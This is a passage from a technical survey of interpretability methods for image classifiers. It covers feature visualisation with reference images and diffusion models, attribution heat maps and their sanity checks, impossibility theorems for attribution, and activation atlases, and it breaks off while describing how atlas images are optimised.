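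The comparison relies on a sort-matching loss, which works on one channel at a time. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations for two reference images, sorted from lowest to highest, are (0, 0, 1, 7) and (0, 2, 3, 9). Averaging them rank by rank gives a target of (0, 1, 2, 8). In the references, then, the pattern is strong in one place and weak elsewhere. Now suppose that the image under construction gives (5, 1, 4, 6), because it contains three copies of the pattern. Its highest value, 6, is paired with the highest target, 8. The next highest, 5, is paired with 2, then 4 with 1, and 1 with 0. Put back in the image's own order, the targets are (2, 0, 1, 8), and the loss is the mean squared difference:

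(3² + 1² + 3² + 2²) / 4 = 5.75

Reducing the loss strengthens the strongest copy and weakens the other two, whereas maximising the channel's total activation would have strengthened all three. The target depends on ranks, not positions, so the pattern may appear anywhere in the image.

For units inside a network, matching every activation from real photographs would also reproduce things that merely tend to appear alongside what the unit detects. If photographs of ears usually have grass behind them, the grass activates its own channels and would appear in the optimised image too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. It computes the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the chosen unit and works backwards, dividing its activation among the neurons that contributed to it. This filter is only as good as the scores, and tests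 of such scores belong to the study of single classifications.

Reference images can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. MACO's picture for channel 1431 of ResNet50 strongly activates the channel but mixes unrelated things. Görgün and colleagues divided the channel's reference crops into clusters and made one picture per cluster. One picture showed an abacus and the other a bell pepper.

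They had each network classify the pictures made for its own classes, then gave the same pictures to CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. They also included DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the class score while matching simpler statistics of the activations. The table gives the percentage of images that each model assigned to the intended class.

| Images | ResNet50's own verdict | CLIP, ResNet50 images | ViT-L-32's own verdict | CLIP, ViT-L-32 images |
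|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 65.8 |

ResNet50 misclassifies most of the images optimised for its own class scores. One likely reason is that raising the raw score for one class does nothing to hold down the scores of rival classes. VITAL's figures are much better, but part of the comparison favours it because it sets out to imitate recognisable photographs of the class. For another transformer, ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68.2 per cent of VITAL's images and 64.8 per cent of the photographs. An optimised picture can evidently be a clearer example of a class than a real photograph, so recognisability is a poor measure of how accurately the picture represents the network.

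Results for 90 units inside ResNet50 are more informative. Görgün and colleagues compared how strongly each unit responded to its optimised pictures and to its 50 top photographs. The score is the chance that a picture activates the unit more strongly than one of those photographs does, so 0.5 means that neither tends to activate it more. VITAL, which does not aim for high activation, scored 0.56, while the 2017 method and MACO, which do, scored 0.31 and 0.26.

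In the first of two user studies, 58 participants rated how well pictures matched a class name, rated how well pictures of inner units matched photographs that activate those units, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The second task especially suits VITAL, because VITAL builds its pictures from crops of the same kind. The third is fairer, since participants had no label or photograph to compare with. A text model scored how close their descriptions were to the true class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods.

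The second study asked 42 people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, as in MACO's study. For nine inner units, they were correct 95.2 per cent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 per cent with MACO and 87.3 per cent with the 2017 method. For four class units, they were correct 100 per cent of the time with both VITAL and DeepInversion. The questions were probably easy, since scores were high for every method, and thirteen units from one network are a small sample.

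VITAL's images of complex objects, such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners, are confused, and its images of some ViT-L-32 classes, including the scorpion and the water snake, are not clearly recognisable.

### Pictures from a diffusion model

Since 2023 researchers have also used much stronger generators, such as diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from photographs. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. *DiG-IN*, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that also takes a text description. The method computes how a unit's activation depends on the starting noise and on the numerical form of the text, then adjusts both until the generated image activates the unit strongly.

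For units in the last layer before the output, the search needs a good starting description. Augustin and colleagues use a second model to list the objects in the unit's top training images. They then generate pictures of each object and start from the object whose pictures activate the unit most on average, so the top examples influence the result before optimisation begins. The optimised images can still show more than the examples do. Four units in one ResNet all seemed to respond to water, but their optimised images showed different kinds of water, and an image made for one unit did not strongly activate the other three.

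The method can also edit a real photograph. For example, earlier work had linked one unit to the class "fiddler crab" but labelled it spurious, meaning that it responds to something other than the crab. Raising the unit's activation added sand to a photograph of a crab, and lowering it removed the sand, while the crab itself changed little. The network's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically. An earlier method without a generator had reached higher activations, but with artificial patterns that mostly reduced the confidence. The realistic image was more useful here because the network's usual inputs contain sand, not those patterns.

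*DEXTER*, by Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), searches for words instead. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the optimisation changes the words until the picture activates the chosen unit. The words are easy to read and the method needs no training data, but it can only find things that a short text can describe. This works for a class such as "goldfish", but a unit inside the network may respond to a curve or texture that has no name. When another team tried *DEXTER* on one such feature, it reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods.

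In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) report this failure and take it as evidence for searching over images directly. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualisation to the features inside a diffusion model itself. Its search starts from an image that the researchers generated while strengthening the chosen feature, so it too begins near a realistic picture.

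### From one best image to a distribution

Zhou and colleagues question the search for a single best image. They ask instead how the mixture of natural images would change if the unit had to be more active on average. Let p(x) be the natural frequency of image x, s(x) the unit's activation, and q(x) the new frequency. They want the average activation under q to reach a target m, with q otherwise as close to p as possible. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

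KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To minimise it, attach a multiplier β to the condition on average activation and a multiplier c to the condition that the frequencies add up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q(x) is zero:

log(q(x) / p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) − c = 0

Solving for q(x) gives the rule

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

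where Z makes the frequencies add up to 1. Each image keeps its natural frequency, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its activation. β is zero if m equals the natural average and rises with m.

A short argument confirms that no other distribution does better. Let r be any distribution whose average activation, E_r[s], is at least m. Since log(q/p) = βs − log Z, we have

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β · E_r[s] − log Z

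KL(q‖p) = βm − log Z

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves KL(r‖q) + β(E_r[s] − m). Neither term can be negative, so r is at least as far from p as q is, and equally far only if r = q.

To illustrate the rule, suppose three images have natural frequencies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and activations of 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the factors are 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives products of 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.346, gives new frequencies of about 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. The table compares this with other choices.

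| Rule | Activation 0 | Activation 1 | Activation 3 | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| β = 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.20 |
| β = 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 2.92 |
| Keep only activations above 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Take the maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

Taking the maximum always returns the third image, however rare it is, and doesn't show that the second also activates the unit. The exponential rule approaches the same result as β grows. At β = 3, the third image already has a frequency of about 0.97, even though it is the rarest. At lower values of β, the rule still returns the other images as well.

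Keeping only images above a threshold, as a search for top examples does, gives the same average activation as the exponential rule with β = 1.39. But its KL divergence from the natural frequencies is 2.30, compared with 1.02 for the exponential rule, and most of the images it keeps only just pass the threshold. A practical drawback of the exponential rule is that 47 per cent of its samples, in the same row of the table, do not activate the unit at all. A viewer who saw four samples might learn little, so in practice β has to be large.

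Zhou and colleagues add that the peak of a distribution can look unlike typical samples from it. If each pixel varies independently around grey, following a bell curve, the most probable image is plain grey, yet practically every sample is visibly noisy. An image that maximises activation minus a penalty is a peak of this kind.

In one of their examples, the images for a feature at low activations showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a ball. At high activations they consistently showed a tennis ball. A picture of the maximum alone would have suggested a ball detector and hidden the court-like patterns.

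### Sampling the distribution on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model to represent p, since nobody can list every natural image. At each step of generation, the model predicts what the finished image will look like. Their method, EnergyDPS, computes how changing the current noisy image would affect the feature's activation for that prediction, then moves the noisy image slightly in the direction that raises the activation. The result follows the exponential rule only approximately, because exact sampling needs a correction at every noise level, and nobody can compute that correction in general. The published version also switches the guidance off whenever the activation passes a set cap.

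They tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, using features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. For 100 random features, they tuned three methods to reach similar activations: 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer, a predecessor of *DEXTER* that optimises the numerical form of a prompt. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On a second measure, NRQM, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer scored almost the same, 6.78 and 6.75, while MACO scored 4.49. In a later layer, EnergyDPS's QualiCLIP advantage over MACO almost disappeared, with scores of 0.428 and 0.427.

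Image quality is a weak guide to whether people can identify a feature, so four people and two AI models also rated sets of four images without knowing which method had made them. They scored how clearly the images in each set shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The four people's scores average about 2.9 for EnergyDPS, 2.0 for MACO and 1.8 for DiffExplainer. All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but its lead over MACO varied widely. One person gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02.

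Zhou and colleagues may not have compared EnergyDPS with the original MACO. They describe their version as optimising pixels directly, and expand the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization", whereas the 2023 method optimises phases and keeps magnitudes fixed. If their description is accurate, the experiment shows only that EnergyDPS beats a form of pixel optimisation.

### Training the network to resist small changes

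All of these methods leave the network alone and change how the picture is made. The adversarial training that Engstrom and colleagues used does the reverse. It chooses the network's weights, θ, by this objective:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of error(x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to image x, which has label y, and ε is the maximum size of δ. Relying on a faint pattern that such a change could reverse does not help a network meet this objective, so networks trained on it give recognisable pictures without a regulariser.

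A second experiment suggests that adversarial training affects more than the images that maximise single units. Engstrom and colleagues took two photographs and changed the pixels of the first until its activations in the layer before the output matched those of the second. The result often still looked like the first photograph when they used an ordinary ResNet-50, but it came to resemble the second when they used the adversarially trained version, even for images from classes outside the training data.

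Later researchers used such networks to help study others. For example, one method for editing a photograph to change a classifier's answer needed an adversarially trained network as well as the classifier under study. *DiG-IN* later replaced the adversarially trained network with Stable Diffusion. In its user study, people preferred *DiG-IN*'s edits in 59.5 per cent of cases and the earlier method's in 18.1 per cent.

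Augustin and colleagues also showed why pictures made from one network cannot be used to explain another. They took two vision transformers of the same design, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially, and optimised images to raise the second network's confidence in a class while lowering the first's. The objects kept their shapes but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The adversarially trained network's confidence in the class rose, while the ordinary network's fell to zero. Someone who saw only pictures from the adversarially trained network would therefore wrongly conclude that shape is enough for the ordinary one.

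### How much of a realistic picture comes from the network

The main objection to all methods that import realism is that a viewer cannot tell which parts of a picture come from the network. The problem is unusually clear in VITAL's class pictures, because researchers choose the reference images by label and the loss compares activations in earlier layers without using the class score. If someone swapped the final weights for "tiger" and "teapot", the method would still draw a tiger for "tiger". A viewer could not detect the swap from the picture alone, but could detect it by checking how the network classifies the picture.

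Görgün and colleagues varied the references while leaving the network unchanged. When they added 20 images from other classes to the reference set for each ResNet50 class, the share of pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent. ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class, so its classifications did not reveal that the pictures had become noticeably worse. The team argues that the method copes well with moderate contamination and that its pictures remain more stable than those of earlier methods. That is reassuring about mislabelled photographs, but it does not help when the references are all correctly labelled and share an irrelevant background.

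Görgün and colleagues leave relevance scores out of their standard class pictures. With the scores, their picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, shows only the cap and the colour of its spores, and omits parts such as the stem that people find useful for recognising a mushroom. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between pictures that people can interpret and pictures that are faithful to the model's reasoning.

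Generators raise the same problem more strongly. Zhou and colleagues repeated their DINOv3 experiment with a diffusion model trained only on faces, and the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They accept that an explanation holds only relative to the chosen generator. In another test, they also optimised the images to match a description of a great white shark. As the match improved, the images changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against adding outside goals. It also shows that very different pictures can activate a feature about equally strongly, and the generator then determines which of them the viewer sees.

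They defend natural images as a reasonable setting for describing the vision model's features because people can inspect them and the model learned from them. They do not equate realism with interpretability, and they concede that a natural-image generator may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. Fel and colleagues concede a similar limit of MACO, since a picture may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal a spurious feature. They avoid learned generators because it is difficult to tell the generator's contribution from the network's. Görgün and colleagues share that concern. They call diffusion models promising but want more research on preventing artefacts that would make the pictures less faithful.

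These replies are reasonable, but they limit what the pictures can be used for. A realistic picture can indicate which natural images activate a unit. It is weak evidence that the unit responds to nothing else, because the method has already excluded most of the alternatives.

*DiG-IN* includes a check that does not depend on the generator. Its generated images suggested that a classifier based on CLIP would label any spoon on a wooden table a "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then searched a large collection of real images for spoons on wooden tables, and the classifier made the same mistake on those. This check is harder for a unit that responds to something without a name, since there is no obvious phrase to search for.

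## Explaining one classification with pictures and heat maps

An optimised image describes a unit without reference to any particular photograph. To explain why a network labelled one photograph "Labrador retriever", a researcher also needs to know which units were active and how much each affected the answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined optimised images with attribution to do this for InceptionV1. Its interactive diagrams let a viewer trace the evidence for a class back through the layers.

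### Pictures as labels

The activations of a hidden layer form a block of numbers, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pairs each activation with the optimised image for its channel, made by the 2017 method, and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. It calls this a semantic dictionary. Many of the images resemble something familiar, such as a floppy ear or a dog's snout. In a 2018 Google blog post of the same title, Olah and Satyanarayan contrast the unhelpful statement "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with "the floppy ear detector fired".

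The team preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to ears of slightly different length and droopiness. But someone who sees the picture will probably still think "floppy ear", as the blog post's wording suggests.

The same technique can label positions. The team visualised all the activations at each position together, arranged the pictures in a grid, and scaled each picture by the strength of its activations. The grids for early layers show edges, and those for later layers show more complex shapes and parts of objects.

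### Attribution by position and by channel

An active channel may have little effect on the answer. The team estimated the effect of each neuron with a linear approximation:

attribution = a · ∂S/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation and S is the output for a class. The product a × ∂S/∂a estimates how much S would fall if a dropped to zero, assuming the rate ∂S/∂a stayed constant.

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, one on the dog's ear and one on the grass. Raising the "floppy ear" channel by 1 raises the Labrador score by 0.5, and raising the "pointed ear" channel by 1 lowers it by 0.5.

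| Channel | On the ear | On the grass | Channel total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Pointed ear | 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | −1 |
| Position total | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The column totals give attribution by position, which a researcher can display as a heat map. The row totals give attribution by channel. Both sets of totals lose information. In this example, the grass looks irrelevant because both channels responded to it but their effects cancelled out. Looking at every neuron separately would avoid the problem, but a layer can have tens of thousands of them.

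For attribution by position, the team calculated how much each position contributed to each of the 1,000 classes, then compressed the results into a single map. For attribution by channel, they displayed the optimised images of the channels that contributed most to a class. Pointing at one of these images brings up a heat map of where in the photograph that channel was active. A viewer can also compare the channels that support two rival classes, or follow attribution from one hidden layer to another. For the Labrador, the resulting explanation is that the network detected a floppy ear, which raised the probability of "Labrador retriever".

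### Grouping channels with matrix factorisation

Even hundreds of channels are too many for a person to examine, so the team combined those that were active together. They flattened the block of activations into a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ W · H

Each column of W is a map of where one group is active, and the matching row of H lists how much each channel contributes to that group. Take three positions (ear, cheek and grass) and three channels (floppy ear, short fur and grass blades), with these activations:

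| Position | Floppy ear | Short fur | Grass blades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheek | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce the table exactly. One has strengths of 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions and combines the channels in the proportions 2, 1 and 0. The other is active only on the grass and contains only the grass channel. In a real layer the match is approximate, and the algorithm minimises the mean squared error. The team used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in W or H, because they found it gave more independent and meaningful groups. Each group can then have its own optimised image and attribution. The groups fit only one photograph, so another photograph needs a new set.

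Factorising activations preserves what the network detected, which may differ from what affected its answer. A neuron with an activation of 0.2 and a rate of 10 contributes 2 to the score, as much as the floppy-ear neuron in the first example. Leaving it out adds only 0.04 to the total squared error, whereas leaving out an activation of 4 adds 16. The algorithm may therefore drop a small activation that strongly affects the score. The team point out that one can factorise the attributions instead, but they prioritise activations in the groups they present.

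### How two errors can support each other

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls its interfaces speculative and ends by discussing whether people should trust them. One doubt is whether a neuron means the same thing in different photographs, and whether its optimised image captures that meaning. The team had found many InceptionV1 neurons that seemed meaningful, but also polysemantic ones. They had chosen this network partly because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so the labels may work less well in other networks.

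The team also have doubts about attribution, because inputs can interact. Suppose the score S = a × b, with a = 2 and b = 3, so that S is 6. The linear approximation attributes 6 to each input. This is correct in the sense that removing either input would reduce the score to zero, but the attributions add up to twice the score. If we instead start from zero and raise a first, the score doesn't change until b rises, so b gets all the credit. If we raise b first, a gets it all. The team call this path dependence. They consider attribution between adjacent layers sound, because the relationship there is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they say only that in their experience attribution from high-level features is much more consistent than attribution from pixels.

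Errors in the labels and the attribution can combine into a convincing but false explanation. For example, the "floppy ear" channel might also respond to folded cloth, and the Labrador might be lying on a crumpled blanket. The blanket would then activate the channel and raise the Labrador score. Meanwhile, a heat map over the pixels might be brightest along the dog's outline because the contrast is strongest there. A viewer who sees a picture of an ear, a high attribution and heat on the dog would conclude that the network recognised the ears, since the label and the heat map seem to support each other. A map of the channel's activations would reveal the blanket, but a viewer who already has a coherent explanation has little reason to look at it.

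A longer explanation is more likely to contain an error. If each label and each attribution had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, an explanation based on three channels would be entirely right only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). Errors may also share a source, because optimised images and attributions both depend on gradients. To remove the noise and checkerboard patterns that max pooling causes in the maps, the team spread each pooling gradient over several inputs and cancelled the checkerboards, so the cleaner maps show an altered gradient.

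### Checking maps against a random network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. A map that hardly changes when the network has lost everything it learned cannot help anyone debug that network.

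They also shuffled the labels of two small image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. A method that explains how images relate to their labels should produce different maps for these networks than for normally trained ones.

| Method | How it makes a map | Effect of random weights |
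|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the class score to each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients, and keeps positive values | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | Looks similar, but signs are scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient along a path from a blank image, then multiplies by the difference from that image | Looks similar, but signs are scrambled |
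| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradients and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

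The results for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients depend on how one compares the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by importance stayed similar when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The outline survives because these methods multiply gradients by the input. In a picture of a digit on a black background, every background pixel has a value of zero, so its product is zero whatever the gradient.

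Edges can also appear without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to some of the attribution maps.

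This is relevant to the Labrador because activation × gradient has the same form as gradient × input. In the example with two channels and two positions, choosing the sign of each rate at random would still leave the floppy ear with the largest absolute attribution. A channel can therefore appear important mainly because it is highly active.

### Criticism of the check

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can determine the result of a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random network might both highlight it. They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation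 highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. This shows that its maps can depend on training, but the concern about ordinary photographs remains, because its maps barely changed on those. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map independent of the network is useless for debugging, but they suspect that the check is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

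The measure of similarity is another weakness. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, a common measure of how alike two images look. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of corresponding patches in maps A and B, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero when C is small. A method that outputs random noise would therefore get an excellent score, and noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

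Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever the weights above, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. This argument is convincing for partial randomisation, but it does not explain why Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer.

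In tests that covered parts of an image with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients did. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should not choose a method by the randomisation check alone. Researchers still use the check, with changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces SSIM with rank correlation and the similarity of local edge directions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the check as a supplementary diagnostic. After the last three layers of VGG16 were randomised, maps from one of that paper's own methods had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only about 0.5.

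### Tests that remove pixels

Covering parts of an image is a more direct test of a heat map, but the result depends on what replaces the covered parts. For example, if a unit computes 3a + 4b and its input is a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, replacing a with zero lowers the activation by 2.7 and replacing b with zero lowers it by 0.4, so a map that ranks a first does better. If the test instead lowers each value by 0.1, the activation falls by 0.3 for a and 0.4 for b, so a map that ranks b first does better.

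Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a similar result for linear models in general, where replacing pixels with zero favours gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, and adding random noise favours the plain gradient. They then compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking on ResNet50 varied greatly depending on what replaced the pixels. The good result for Guided Backpropagation may therefore be partly due to the choice of blurred patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, adds that the size of the altered regions and the choice of class score also matter.

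Picard and colleagues propose making the replacement with feature visualisation. They use MACO to optimise an image that brings the activations in the layer before the output close to zero, so that the image contains little the network can use but still looks fairly similar to the network's normal inputs. This improves on the usual replacements but makes the test of a heat map depend on an optimised image.

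### What an attribution cannot determine

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, for any model that sums a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others.

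A model with one feature, where the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, shows why this causes trouble. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), so the attribution doesn't depend on the shape of f between or around these points.

| Model | Attribution | Effect of a small increase from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | Output rises |
| f(x) = 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |
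| f(x) = 2x up to 0.5, then 2 − 2x | 0 | Output falls faster |

A positive attribution therefore does not show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not show that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise the example. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, they can construct a model that has both, by bending the function elsewhere. It follows that any test based only on the attribution satisfies

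sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity the guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Random guessing does equally well.

The theorem requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models rich enough to include simple bent functions, which neural networks normally satisfy. It concerns the worst case over all such models, so attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on three image datasets, with ten networks for each, by checking whether attributions could predict if the output was sensitive to a pixel and if changing that pixel would raise or lower the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, but so did the gradient and two other local methods. Single pixels are a hard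 test, and people usually read heat maps by region, so this result does not show how useful the maps are for whole objects.

Some questions still have reliable answers. All the common methods work for linear models, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. One can also change the input many times and observe the output. Suppose the output can change by at most as much as the input does, and we want to detect a change of more than 0.01 when one feature varies by up to 0.05. With n random trials, the chance of detecting it is at least

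1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five trials are enough to reach 92 per cent. When ten features vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90 per cent takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

The Labrador attribution is not complete in general, as the product a × b showed, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But the attribution uses the gradient to estimate the effect of removing an activation, which is not a small change. A researcher can measure that effect by setting the floppy-ear channel to zero and running the network again. Later work has produced a corresponding check and proof for optimised images.

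### Attribution in 2026

Recent experiments give little reason to trust a heat map on its own. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first version, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The classifier trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. AUROC is a measure of accuracy for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

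The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. Adding a watermark to a test image roughly doubled the relative importance of the watermarked area for all three classifiers, including the one that had never seen a watermark. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in importance, depending on the attribution method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. The methods included two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique that VITAL uses to filter its reference images.

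Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect what stands out in the image. That conclusion is less certain because they ignored the signs of the attributions, which had carried most of the information about training in the 2018 checks. A watermark can also affect a classifier that did not learn to rely on it, so heat on the watermark is not always wrong. The experiment does establish that such heat cannot identify a learned shortcut. Clark and colleagues also warn against building these methods into larger workflows without closer scrutiny, which applies to the interfaces of 2018.

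A method that works on one network may fail on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight vision networks, using 1,000 photographs with outlined objects. One measure was how often the hottest pixel fell inside a box around the object. For Grad-CAM, it did so in 98 per cent of images on ResNet-50 but 55 per cent on one efficient vision transformer, where a random pixel would fall inside the box about 60 per cent of the time. When the methods were ranked by this measure on each network, the average correlation between the networks' rankings was only 0.35. The results also depended on the measure. When the paper measured how much of the heat lay on the object itself, none of the gradient and Grad-CAM methods it scored exceeded 60 per cent on any network. Heat on the background is not necessarily an error, since a classifier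 may use the background.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are strongly correlated, no method can rank all of them in a way that is both faithful to each model and stable across retrained models. Their theorem is about how important features are to a model overall, mainly for tables of data, so it does not rule out a faithful heat map for one photograph. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends attribution for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but says it is not enough on its own to explain a network's internal computation.

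## The activation atlas: a map of what a layer represents

The diagrams in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explain one photograph at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to a million photographs to give an overview of what a whole layer of InceptionV1 represents. An activation atlas is a map of small optimised images, arranged so that similar activations lie near each other. One atlas led the researchers to suspect that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would make the network label the whale "great white shark". When they tried it, the label changed.

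### From a million activations to a map

One photograph produces hundreds of activation vectors in each convolutional layer, one for every position. Each vector lists the activations of all the channels there, and may contain 512 numbers. To make an atlas of a layer, the team followed these steps:

1. Run one million random photographs from ImageNet's training set through the network, and keep the vector from one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
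2. Lay the vectors out in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Draw a grid over the layout and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Optimise an image for each average and put it in the cell.

This procedure uses optimisation twice. In step 2, UMAP moves a million points until, as far as possible, neighbours in the layer are also neighbours on the map. In step 4, gradient ascent changes pixels until an image produces roughly the target activations. The pictures rely on the 2017 regularisers, so they can gain or lose details in the same way as pictures of single units. Errors in the layout affect which pictures appear side by side and which vectors are averaged together.

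To draw a picture for an average vector v, one could maximise the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the image produces. But a strong activation in the wrong direction can also give a large dot product. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h · v) · cosⁿ(angle)

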